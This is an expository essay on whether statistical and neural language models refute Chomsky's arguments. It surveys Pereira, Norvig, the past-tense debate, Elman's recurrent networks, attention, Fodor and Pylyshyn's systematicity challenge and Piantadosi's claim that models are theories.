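Chomsky is making two claims here. One is that being grammatical is different from being probable. The other is that a statistical model cannot tell these two strings apart, and this is false, as a small example can show. Suppose that a model's entire experience of English is this text:

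> Colorless hot gases rise quickly. Big green frogs jump quickly. Big new ideas spread quickly. Big old dogs bark furiously. Big old dogs sleep soundly.

A word-pair model estimates the probability of each word from the word before it. In the training text, "big" occurs four times and "old" follows it twice, so "old" has a probability of 2/4 after "big". "Green" never follows "colorless", so its probability after that word is zero. The model multiplies the probabilities of the words in a sentence, so a single zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. The reversed string also gets zero, since "sleep" never follows "furiously". The modeller could set aside a little probability for pairs that have not occurred, but if every such pair gets the same amount, the two strings still have equal probabilities.

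Now suppose that the model predicts the next word in two steps, first its class and then the word itself:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c)$$

Here $x$ is the previous word, $y$ is the next word and $c$ is the class of the next word. The classes are "hidden" because the text has no labels for them, and the training procedure has to find a way of sorting the words that fits the text well. Say that it has found four classes, which correspond to adjectives (10 of the 25 words in the text), nouns, verbs and adverbs (5 each). An adjective follows "colorless", a noun follows "green", a verb follows "ideas" and an adverb follows "sleep". To allow for everything that such a small sample leaves out, let the class that did follow a word have a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1. The first string then has the probability

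$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times \left(0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \times \left(0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^3 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-6}$$

In the reversed string, every word belongs to a class that did not follow the previous word in the text, so its probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times \left(0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 \times \left(0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{10}\right)^2 = 1.6 \times 10^{-9}$$

The grammatical string is about 4,800 times as probable as its reversal, although the text contains no pair of neighbouring words from either.

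In *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), Pereira trained a model with 16 hidden classes on newspaper text and found that it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Such a model also has much less to learn. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it needs about 320,000 numbers, while a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries. Pereira argued that Chomsky had tacitly assumed that a probabilistic model must give zero probability to anything that has not occurred. This is true only if the model uses raw frequencies as its probabilities, which is a poor method because it fits the accidents of the sample. Better methods existed before Chomsky wrote, including one by Alan Turing and I. J. Good that Good published in 1953.

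Chomsky's sentence is famous enough to appear in newspapers, which might have distorted the result, so Norvig repeated the experiment in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with books printed between 1800 and 1954. His model was cruder and had no word classes, but it still made the sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the reversal. He also found that every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence had occurred before. Sprouse and colleagues calculate, using sequences of three words, that the sentence is about 38 times as probable as the reversal, and they concede that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings.

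Even so, probability does not measure grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, which is 64 times lower, because the second string has rarer words. Even an ideal statistical model would rank some ungrammatical strings above grammatical ones, since a string's probability also depends on its length and plausibility. Chomsky correctly predicted that ranking strings by probability would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list. A fair test therefore has to compare strings that differ only in grammaticality.

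### Dependencies inside dependencies

Chomsky's other argument doesn't depend on which sentences people have used. *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) gives the fullest version, which concerns machines with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine produces a word each time it moves from one state to another, and its current state alone determines what it can do next. The word-pair model is a machine of this kind, with the last word as its state. Chomsky argues that no such machine, with or without probabilities, can generate all the sentences of English and no others.

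The reason is that some words in English require a partner later in the sentence. "If" goes with "then", "either" with "or", and a singular subject with a singular verb. A whole sentence can stand between the partners, and it can contain further pairs:

> If either the man who said that it rained is arriving today or the train is late, then we should wait.

The pairs close in the reverse of the order they opened, so "is" goes with "man", "or" with "either" and "then" with "if". Chomsky compares this with an artificial language in which every sentence is a string of the letters a and b followed by its mirror image, such as "abba" or "aabbaa". When the machine reaches the middle of a sentence, its state must determine the whole second half. A first half of $m$ letters can take $2^m$ forms, each of which needs a different ending, so the machine needs at least $2^m$ states, which is over a million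 for twenty letters. However many states a machine has, some mirror sentences will be too long for it. English puts no fixed limit on nesting, so these machines fail on it for the same reason.

Even if nobody utters a sentence with twenty open pairs, Chomsky argued that limiting sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible but useless. Under such a limit, he held, even a bare list of sentences would count as a grammar, and any grammar of this type would be hopelessly complex. A single rule that a sentence may consist of "if", a sentence, "then" and another sentence covers every depth, while a finite-state machine would need separate states for each depth.

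Norvig accepts the argument, but only against models that look back a fixed number of words. His example is "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment", which requires "fiddles" if the subject is "she". Such a model will fail once there are enough "evers" between the subject and the verb. Other probabilistic models need not have this limit. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for instance, has rules like the one for "if" and "then" and gives each rule a probability. It can nest sentences to any depth and still assign a probability to every sentence. Norvig adds that a grammar without probabilities is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

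The 1956 proof is about memory, not probability as such. It also can't settle what today's language models are. A network on a real computer has a finite number of states, but so does a brain, and the proof strictly applies to both. Chomskyans credit people with a rule that would work at any depth of nesting if memory didn't run out, and the proof does not rule out a network that has learned a similar rule.

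Chomsky was more careful in 1957 than people often suggest. He concluded that statistical models offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions of syntax, but allowed in a footnote that statistical studies of how people use a grammar could be rewarding. He also did not rule out a subtler relation between statistics and syntax, although he saw obvious flaws in every proposal he knew of. By 1969 he was less cautious, calling the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion in a line that Norvig quotes.

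### Two ideas of success

By 2011, statistical methods dominated language technology. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about their success. Chomsky replied that there had been some successes and a lot of failures. He said the field was using a notion of success that he thought was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

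He explained what he meant the next year in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He imagined someone who wants to replace the physics department by filming what happens outside the window and feeding endless videotapes into the biggest computer available. The computer would predict what happens there next much better than physicists could. But physicists learned how things move by thinking about frictionless planes, which don't exist, and no amount of film would have given them that understanding. Chomsky said that better statistics can likewise give an ever closer approximation to the archives of *The Wall Street Journal*, "but you learn nothing about the language".

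Chomsky's reasoning rests on the distinction between competence and performance. What people write depends on their grammar and on many other things, and a model that fits the text fits their combined effects. A biologist who wanted to understand digestion wouldn't begin by pooling data from everyone, including people with stomach flu. Chomsky told Katz that he did not object to probability theory itself and that what mattered was its purpose.

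Norvig, who was Google's director of research at the time, replied that science has always needed accurate description as well as theory. He thinks engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also thinks Chomsky overlooks probability because he looks at language from the speaker's side. A speaker may know exactly what to say, but a listener has to work out what the speaker most likely meant from a noisy, ambiguous signal. Probabilistic models can also provide insight. The ideal gas law ignores the motion of individual molecules and summarises them statistically, yet physicists learn more from it than they would from a record of every molecule.

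The gas law is a good counterexample to the idea that statistics and insight exclude each other. It is a weaker defence of language models, because it relates only a handful of quantities and physicists can derive it from first principles. Norvig grants that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading the parameters one by one. He suggests studying where the model succeeds and fails, and how its performance improves with more data.

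Two of Norvig's other examples support opposite sides of the debate. In one, every US Supreme Court justice present shakes hands with every other, and the task is to give the number of handshakes for up to nine justices. A table does this as accurately as the formula $n(n-1)/2$. But Norvig points out that if Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45, while the table has no entry. This supports Chomsky's view that matching the data isn't enough. The other example shows that counting can expose a flaw in a familiar rule, "I before E except after C". In a corpus of a trillion words, "I before E" alone picks the right order about 79 per cent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent.

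The disagreement is therefore partly about which mistake is worse. Norvig borrows the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two cultures. Members of one assume that a fairly simple process produced the data and try to identify it. Members of the other accept a complicated function if it predicts new data well, and do not claim that nature works that way. The second approach is reasonable for someone building a translation system, but it does not give a linguist who wants to know why English has the rules it has an explanation of them.

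### Epicycles

Some critics make this objection by comparing neural networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, a comparison that Futrell and Mahowald discuss. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the paths of the planets using epicycles, circles that move on other circles. Enough circles can approximate any path, so the accuracy of the predictions is no evidence of why the planets move as they do. If neural networks can likewise approximate any pattern, we can learn nothing about language from their success with it.

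One answer to the comparison with Ptolemy's epicycles is that a network able to represent any pattern may still learn some patterns much more readily than others. In their later reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald argue that what a large network learns depends less on the hard limits of what it can represent than on soft preferences within those limits. If those preferences fit the patterns of human languages, the network's success is informative in a way that the success of epicycles is not. This is a better answer than pointing out that language models handle sentences absent from their training data, because Ptolemy's system also predicted positions that nobody had yet observed.

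Chomsky denies that language models fit human language. In an interview in *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Mirfakhraie, 2023), he said that they do just as well with impossible languages, which no child could acquire in the normal way. He compared them to a physicist who lists many things that happen and many that can't, without distinguishing the two. Experiments can test whether networks learn possible and impossible languages equally well. If they don't, the comparison with epicycles is much weaker.

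### The essay on ChatGPT

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published the best-known version of the argument from explanation in *The New York Times* in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* contrasts a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" with a mind that works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull is a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company.

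Their main example is an apple. If someone lets go of it and says "The apple falls", that is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen but for gravity. "That is thinking," they write. They hold that machine learning offers only description and prediction, so its predictions will always be "superficial and dubious". They regard even successful prediction without explanation as pseudoscience. They suggest that a program may, for example, misread "John is too stubborn to talk to".

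They also appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists look for powerful and highly improbable theories, which would suggest that a system that deals in probabilities does the opposite. This argument confuses two kinds of probability. A theory is improbable in Popper's sense if it makes substantial claims about the world and could easily turn out to be wrong. A language model estimates how likely words are in a context, and it can favor likely words without favoring timid theories. The next sentence in a textbook chapter on relativity may be highly predictable even though the theory it states is improbable in Popper's sense.

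The last part of the essay is about morality. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and, when pressed, replied that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and his co-authors see in this "something like the banality of evil". They also say that the programmers restricted what ChatGPT could contribute to controversial discussions, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay flooded the internet with racist and misogynistic messages in 2016. If so, the evasive answers reflect a company's decision and are poor evidence about what a statistical learner can do.

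The claim about explanation is more serious and goes beyond the 1957 arguments. Chomsky and colleagues say that the deepest flaw of these programs is that they cannot state "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case". A chatbot can easily produce the sentence about the apple and gravity, but this proves little because many people have written sentences like it. A fair test needs questions whose answers nobody has written yet.

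### What the proofs answer

Mathematics provides such cases because it is largely about showing what is and isn't possible. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models, working with varying degrees of autonomy, solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

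That summer, OpenAI released solutions to ten mathematics problems. For at least a decade, no one had made progress on the main result for any of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, at the prices of a model already on sale, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving. According to the company's account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated them into a formal language.

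These results refute some of the 2023 essay, in which Chomsky and colleagues wrongly predicted that programs like ChatGPT could not get this far. A counterexample shows that something a conjecture ruled out is possible, and a proof shows that something must be true. Systems that produce new counterexamples and proofs can therefore distinguish the possible from the impossible, at least in mathematics. They also do more than memorise, which is what Chomsky and colleagues said "learn" means for machines.

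The proofs don't refute other parts of the argument. The systems that found them have almost certainly had training beyond next-word prediction, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough. A proof also differs from a causal explanation, such as explaining the apple's fall by gravity, so a defender of the essay could still ask for a new physical theory. And proving theorems doesn't explain why English speakers accept one sentence and reject another.

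In mathematics too, a proof can establish a result without explaining it. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI-generated proof of one of his own open problems. He and a colleague had an AI check the proof for faults, and it found none. He believed the proof was correct but struggled to see the intuition behind it, even though it was in his own research area, and he eventually decided it would be easiest to prove the result himself. His experience illustrates what Chomsky told Katz, that getting the right result and understanding why it holds are separate achievements. It doesn't mark a boundary between people and machines, because human proofs can be opaque too.

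### Trained on strings

The 1957 arguments recur in the current exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Bolhuis and colleagues, including Andrea Moro, Stephen Crain and Sandiway Fong, call language models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic models of strings. They say such models are nothing new, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a probabilistic analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. In their view, the models' probabilistic nature contrasts completely with the recursive function by which people build hierarchical thoughts. They conclude that a language model may quack like a duck but "can never be one" in its current probabilistic form.

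Futrell and Mahowald think that this and many similar objections depend on one line of reasoning, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. The straw man is the picture of a language model as an overgrown Markov model, which critics attack instead of the real thing. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models belong with Markov models, because both are statistical and learn from the surface of strings.
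3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work of 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

The argument looks valid only because "surface statistics" changes meaning between the second and third steps. In the second, it covers any system that learns from strings and gives them probabilities. In the third, it has to mean counts of short word sequences, or at most what a finite-state machine can capture, because those are the models Chomsky examined. Futrell and Mahowald compare the critics to someone who cites the Wright brothers' first flights to argue that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. They reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent something more abstract. Probabilistic context-free grammars are both probabilistic and hierarchical, and linguists can even add probabilities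 to minimalist grammars, which formalise Chomsky's recent theory. A large literature also describes programs that recover hidden hierarchical structure from plain strings.

The reconstruction is a fair reading of this part of Bolhuis and colleagues' case. They do infer that the models cannot be recursive because they are probabilistic, and the existence of probabilistic grammars refutes that inference. But they conclude that the models cannot tell us anything about human language, which is a different claim from step four, and they have other reasons for it. For instance, children go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not, and Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing like this in the training of a network. That objection would stand even if the network ended up with a perfect hierarchical grammar.

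The four steps match Chomsky's own position less well. In 1957 he rejected the statistical models of the time but did not rule out better ones. In the interview with Mirfakhraie, he names two flaws of language models that do not appear in the four steps. The "minor" flaw is that the models need astronomical amounts of data, and the "major" one is that they learn impossible languages equally well.

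Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that some critics do not rely on this reasoning. One of them, Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He can accept that the aliens know English. Futrell and Mahowald respond by imagining dolphin scientists who study how animals catch prey and get some sharks to examine. They argue that the dolphins would learn a lot from the comparison, even though sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. The dolphins might, but they would have to check what they learned against their own species before using it to explain how dolphins hunt.

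## How did connectionists answer that a network could learn language without built-in rules?

Connectionists made their best-known early case with single words. Children learning English usually go through three stages with the past tense. They begin with a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and get "came" and "went" right. Later they start saying "comed" or even "camed", and if an adult teaches them an invented verb such as "rick", they say "ricked". Then they gradually return to the correct irregular forms. Adults don't say "comed", so many researchers took the second stage as strong evidence that children had learned a rule and were applying it too widely.

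Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that goes through the same stages as children, although it contains no statement of the rule. They compared it to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but balls of wax pressing on one another produce it.

### Learning the past tense

The network has 460 input units and 460 output units. Each stands for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow. The verb "come" switches on the input units that fit its sounds, and the output units should then describe "came". Every input unit has a weighted connection to every output unit. The chance that output unit $i$ switches on is

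$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(n_i - \theta_i)/T}}, \qquad n_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij}$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units, $\theta_i$ is a threshold and $T$ sets how random the outcome is. If a unit stays off when it should be on, the training program raises the weights from all the active inputs by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the reverse.

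A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows where the three stages come from. Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The pattern 1-4-7 is an exception and stays as it is. After 20 rounds of training on only these two patterns, the network got each output unit right almost 90 per cent of the time. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them regular. Ten rounds later it treated 1-4-7 as regular, because the 17 regular patterns together changed the weights more than the one exception did. Once the network made few errors on the regular patterns, the exception had more influence on the weights, and after 500 rounds the network could handle both.

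The full simulation began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more verbs, of which 334 were regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell at once, and for about 20 rounds forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct ones. They then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set, and it got over 90 per cent of the output features right. It produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling". It also produced "typeded", and "membled" as a past tense of "mail".

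### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince's reply, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), rested partly on the network's own test results. The network gave the correct form as its only strong answer for 48 of the 72 regular verbs tested. It had no strong answer for six, including "jump", and at least one strong wrong answer for the other 18. Pinker and Prince counted these 24 verbs, or 33 per cent, as failures. Rumelhart and McClelland had stressed that the correct form was among the strong answers for 60 verbs. Both counts are accurate, but the stricter one is more appropriate for a model of adult speakers, who don't hesitate between "mailed" and "membled".

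Pinker and Prince traced such failures to the lack of a variable. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any stem, whatever it sounds like. The network can only connect particular sound features with other sound features, so it may produce no answer for an unusual verb.

They also objected that the network represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same pieces. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave them unchanged, though no human language forms words by reversing them. This objection is an early version of Chomsky's complaint that language models learn impossible languages too well.

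Pinker and Prince's most damaging point concerned the three stages. The network began to produce "comed" exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to 80 per cent. But in records of four children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that regular verbs stayed at about half of the verbs the children used, with no jump before the errors began. Plurals are an even clearer case. Almost all English nouns have regular plurals, so children never go through a period when irregular plurals dominate, yet a boy named Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

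Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple program that proposes explicit rules, strengthens a rule each time a verb fits it and lets the rules compete. It too can get an irregular verb right at first and later regularise it. The three stages are therefore weak evidence for networks over rules. They show that the learner is sensitive to how many verbs follow a pattern, which either kind of system can be.

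It took three decades to find out which of these objections apply to any network and which only to that one. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a design that engineers had developed for translation. It reads a verb's sounds in order, which solves the problem with "algalgal", and then produces the past tense one sound at a time. They took 4,039 verbs and held back a tenth for the final test. The network got 98.9 per cent of the unseen regular verbs right. It got only 28.6 per cent of the unseen irregular verbs right, but its errors on these were regularisations like "throwed", which people also make, and it produced no blends like "ated". A rule-learning program scored 100 per cent on regular verbs and zero on irregular ones, even those it had trained on.

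Pinker and Prince were therefore wrong if they thought that no network could reliably extend the regular pattern to new verbs. It is less clear whether such a network resembles a human learner. Kirov and Cotterell make no strong claim that it learns as children do, though they found that it matched people's treatment of invented verbs better than the rule program did. Corkery and colleagues (2019) retrained the network several times and found that the match varied from run to run and was on average worse than an older rule-based model's.

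In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson set out how the two theories' predictions differ. If Pinker is right, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it to all verbs alike, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule system separately. A connectionist account predicts the opposite. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear which side had won.

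### Rules or resemblance in a language model

The honeycomb argument also counts against the claim that language models have learned rules. If behaviour can follow a rule without there being a rule inside, then correct grammar doesn't prove that a model has learned one. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a case where rules and resemblance predict different results. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". Words in "-ish" almost always take "-ness", so both accounts predict "friquishness" for the invented word "friquish", but words in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two endings.

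Hofmann and colleagues fitted two kinds of program to the training text of GPT-J, an open language model. One kind learns rules, and the other compares new words with stored examples. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule programs predicted the noun "pepulativity". The example-based program predicted "pepulativeness" when it counted every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

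On 50 invented words ending in "-ous", the example-based program agreed with GPT-J about 70 per cent of the time and the better rule program 66 per cent. For "-ive" the figures were 69 and 66 per cent, not a statistically significant difference. Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the idea that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small gaps, especially since the example-based program still disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten. They also found that GPT-J is swayed by how often each word occurs, whereas people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern.

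### Elman's network

The past-tense network had to be given the correct form of every verb during training. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman avoided this by training a network to predict the next word in a text. The word that followed served as the correct answer.

A network that sees only the current word can't do this well, so Elman gave his network a memory. Between the input and output units is a hidden layer, and after each word the network copies the activity of that layer and feeds it back in with the next word:

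$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden activity after the previous word, $W$ and $U$ are weights that training adjusts, and $f$ keeps the values within a fixed range. Since $h_{t-1}$ also depends on earlier words, the hidden layer can carry traces of the whole sentence so far. Such networks are called recurrent.

Elman wrote a small grammar with 29 words and used it to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words. He represented each word by switching on a different input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that "boy" was more like "girl" than like "eat". The network could not predict exactly which word would come next, so the best it could do was learn what kinds of word were likely. After training, Elman grouped the words by the activity they produced in the network's hidden units. Nouns separated from verbs, and among the nouns, living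 things separated from objects and people from animals. When he replaced every "man" with a new word, "zog", the network treated "zog" much as it had treated "man".

Elman's result addresses Chomsky's argument about "colorless green ideas" more directly than the past-tense work did. Pereira's model handled that sentence with hidden word classes whose number he fixed in advance, whereas Elman's network developed its own groupings. In later work, Elman added relative clauses, and the network learned to predict a plural verb after "boys who Mary chases", although "Mary" and "chases" are singular. Elman trained his networks on tiny artificial languages whose grammars he had written himself. The experiments showed that a network can learn grammatical categories through prediction, but left open whether this would work on real English.

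### What attention adds

A recurrent network must compress all earlier words into one set of hidden values, and details from far back tend to fade. Attention lets a network access the earlier words directly. Translation networks were the first to use it, alongside recurrence, and Kirov and Cotterell's network also uses it. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention instead of recurrence and is the design behind today's language models.

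Suppose a transformer has read "The dogs near the gate" and has to predict the next word. At its current position it computes a list of numbers that acts as a search request. Every word so far also has a list that acts as a label, and the closer a label is to the request, the higher the score $s_j$ for that word. The network turns the scores into shares that add up to one and uses them to mix a third list, $v_j$, which holds what each word can contribute:

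$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

If "dogs" scores 3, "gate" scores 1 and the other three words score 0, then "dogs" gets about 78 per cent of the mixture and "gate" about 11 per cent. The prediction therefore draws mostly on information about a plural noun, which favours "bark" over "barks". Nobody sets these scores by hand, because training adjusts the weights that produce the requests, labels and contents. A large model runs many such searches side by side in each of many layers. It also needs information about each word's position, because the formula alone does not depend on word order.

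Piantadosi (2024) illustrates the effect in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* with a story ChatGPT wrote about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. The model names an ant Alex and correctly uses the name again dozens of words later. A model that used only the previous four or five words couldn't do that. But attention is only a way of finding and combining information, and it doesn't guarantee that the network will treat "the dogs near the gate" as a unit.

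### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and said that it holds throughout human thought. A symbolic theory can explain it because the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, so a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other.

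Fodor and Pylyshyn then presented connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no structured symbols, someone could wire it to represent the first thought and not the second, so it doesn't explain why human minds are always capable of both. If the network does have structured symbols and processes them according to their structure, it is just a way of building a symbolic system out of neuron-like parts. Pinker and Prince similarly distinguished "eliminative" connectionism, which does away with rules, from "implementational" connectionism, which shows how the brain carries them out. They also allowed for a third possibility, in which networks lead researchers to symbols and operations they would not otherwise have proposed.

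Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, tried to escape the dilemma by showing how a network could have structure without separate symbols. He represents each word and each role as a list of numbers, multiplies every word by its role and adds up the results:

$$S = \text{John} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{girl} \otimes \text{loved}$$

The sign ⊗ means multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. If the lists for the two roles, treated as vectors, are at right angles, a simple operation on $S$ recovers who fills each role. Swapping the roles gives the other thought. Yet both words may be spread over the same units, so no part of the network has to be the symbol for John. David Chalmers added in 1990 that a network could learn to turn encoded active sentences into encoded passive ones without first unpacking them into words, as a conventional symbolic program would have to.

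Fodor replied that showing how a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds have to be. This is fair, but the same objection applies to symbolic systems. A programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". To explain systematicity, a symbolic theorist must add that minds have the right sort of rules. A connectionist could add that experience trains minds to have the right sort of weights, and experiments can test whether ordinary training does this.

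### From "jump" to "jump twice"

In a well-known test, *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two steps and "look left and run" becomes a turn, a look and a run. When they split about 20,000 commands at random into training and test sets, the networks got over 99 per cent of the test commands right. In a harder version, the training set included "jump" only on its own, along with many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean has no trouble with "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge was correct for those networks, which had learned thousands of combinations but could rarely extend them to a word they had seen only on its own.

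In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported much better results in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used an ordinary transformer but changed its training, giving it a long series of small tasks, each with a new set of word meanings. "Jump" might mean a different action in each task, so the network could not rely on memorising its meaning. It had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them. On a task with invented words and coloured circles, people gave the systematic answer about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82 per cent, and many of their mistakes were alike. The same method brought errors on the "jump" test below 1 per cent. The network still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in training, or when a sentence had a new kind of structure.

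The 2023 result refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols cannot combine words systematically. It doesn't show that networks become systematic from any reasonable experience, because Lake and Baroni designed the tasks so that only systematic answers succeeded. Researchers still disagreed in 2025. Woydt and colleagues argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that Lake and Baroni's method works only in a very narrow setting and that no network yet combines things as people do. Redhardt, Akram and Schug found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks learned to combine familiar parts in new ways as data and network size increased, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations.

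These results are compatible if systematicity comes in degrees and depends on what a network has practised. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 also required models to combine known ideas in ways nobody had written down, so it is no longer plausible that the largest systems are generally unable to combine ideas. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that they wanted an explanation of why systematicity is guaranteed, and that success that depends on practice is not guaranteed. But people also practise combining words from infancy, so it isn't obvious that human systematicity is guaranteed either.

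### Language models as theories

Piantadosi draws the boldest conclusion from this history. He calls modern language models a victory for Elman's idea and argues that they are themselves theories of language. His example is a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared, and who writes one equation that covers both:

$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

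If measurements fit best when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the second theory is the better fit, so fitting a parameter is a way of comparing theories. In Piantadosi's view, training a language model compares a vast number of possible theories in the same way, and the one that fits best does not use the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He also thinks that the models undermine strong claims for innateness, since they learn grammar with a relatively unconstrained design.

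He anticipates the complaint that nobody can read the resulting theory. The gravity equation can also take the form

$$F(r, \alpha) = \frac{\alpha (r - 1) + 1}{\log\left((e^r)^r\right)}$$

which is the same function, although it is hard to see which value of $\alpha$ stands for which law. The theory is "certainly in there", he says, and finding it takes further work. But the physicist in the example already understood both candidates before fitting anything. With a language model, nobody has written down the candidates, so the further work includes most of what linguists would call producing a theory.

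One of the main objections that Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) raise in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* is that a scientific theory must give explanations that people can interpret. They argue that we learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we learn about how birds fly from aeroplanes. They add that researchers need a separate theory of what speakers know before they can say whether a model knows it too. The tests that Piantadosi cites in the models' favour do depend on distinctions that linguists worked out, but using those distinctions doesn't commit anyone to Chomsky's view of where they come from.

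Kodner and colleagues' best argument is about innateness. Mathematical results show that no method can learn every computable pattern from every kind of data in a feasible amount of time. A learner that succeeds with limited data must favour some patterns over others. Networks have such preferences even when nobody intended them. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks were given a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention followed the hierarchical rule, while recurrent networks without attention followed the linear one.

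This is a good reason to reject the idea that a language model starts as a blank slate. Kodner and colleagues go further and ask what these preferences are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". But the mathematics shows only that a learner needs some bias, not that the bias must be specific to language. A general preference for hierarchy might be just as useful for planning or vision. Piantadosi's opponents also point out that children hear far less language than models are trained on, so children need a bias more than machines do.

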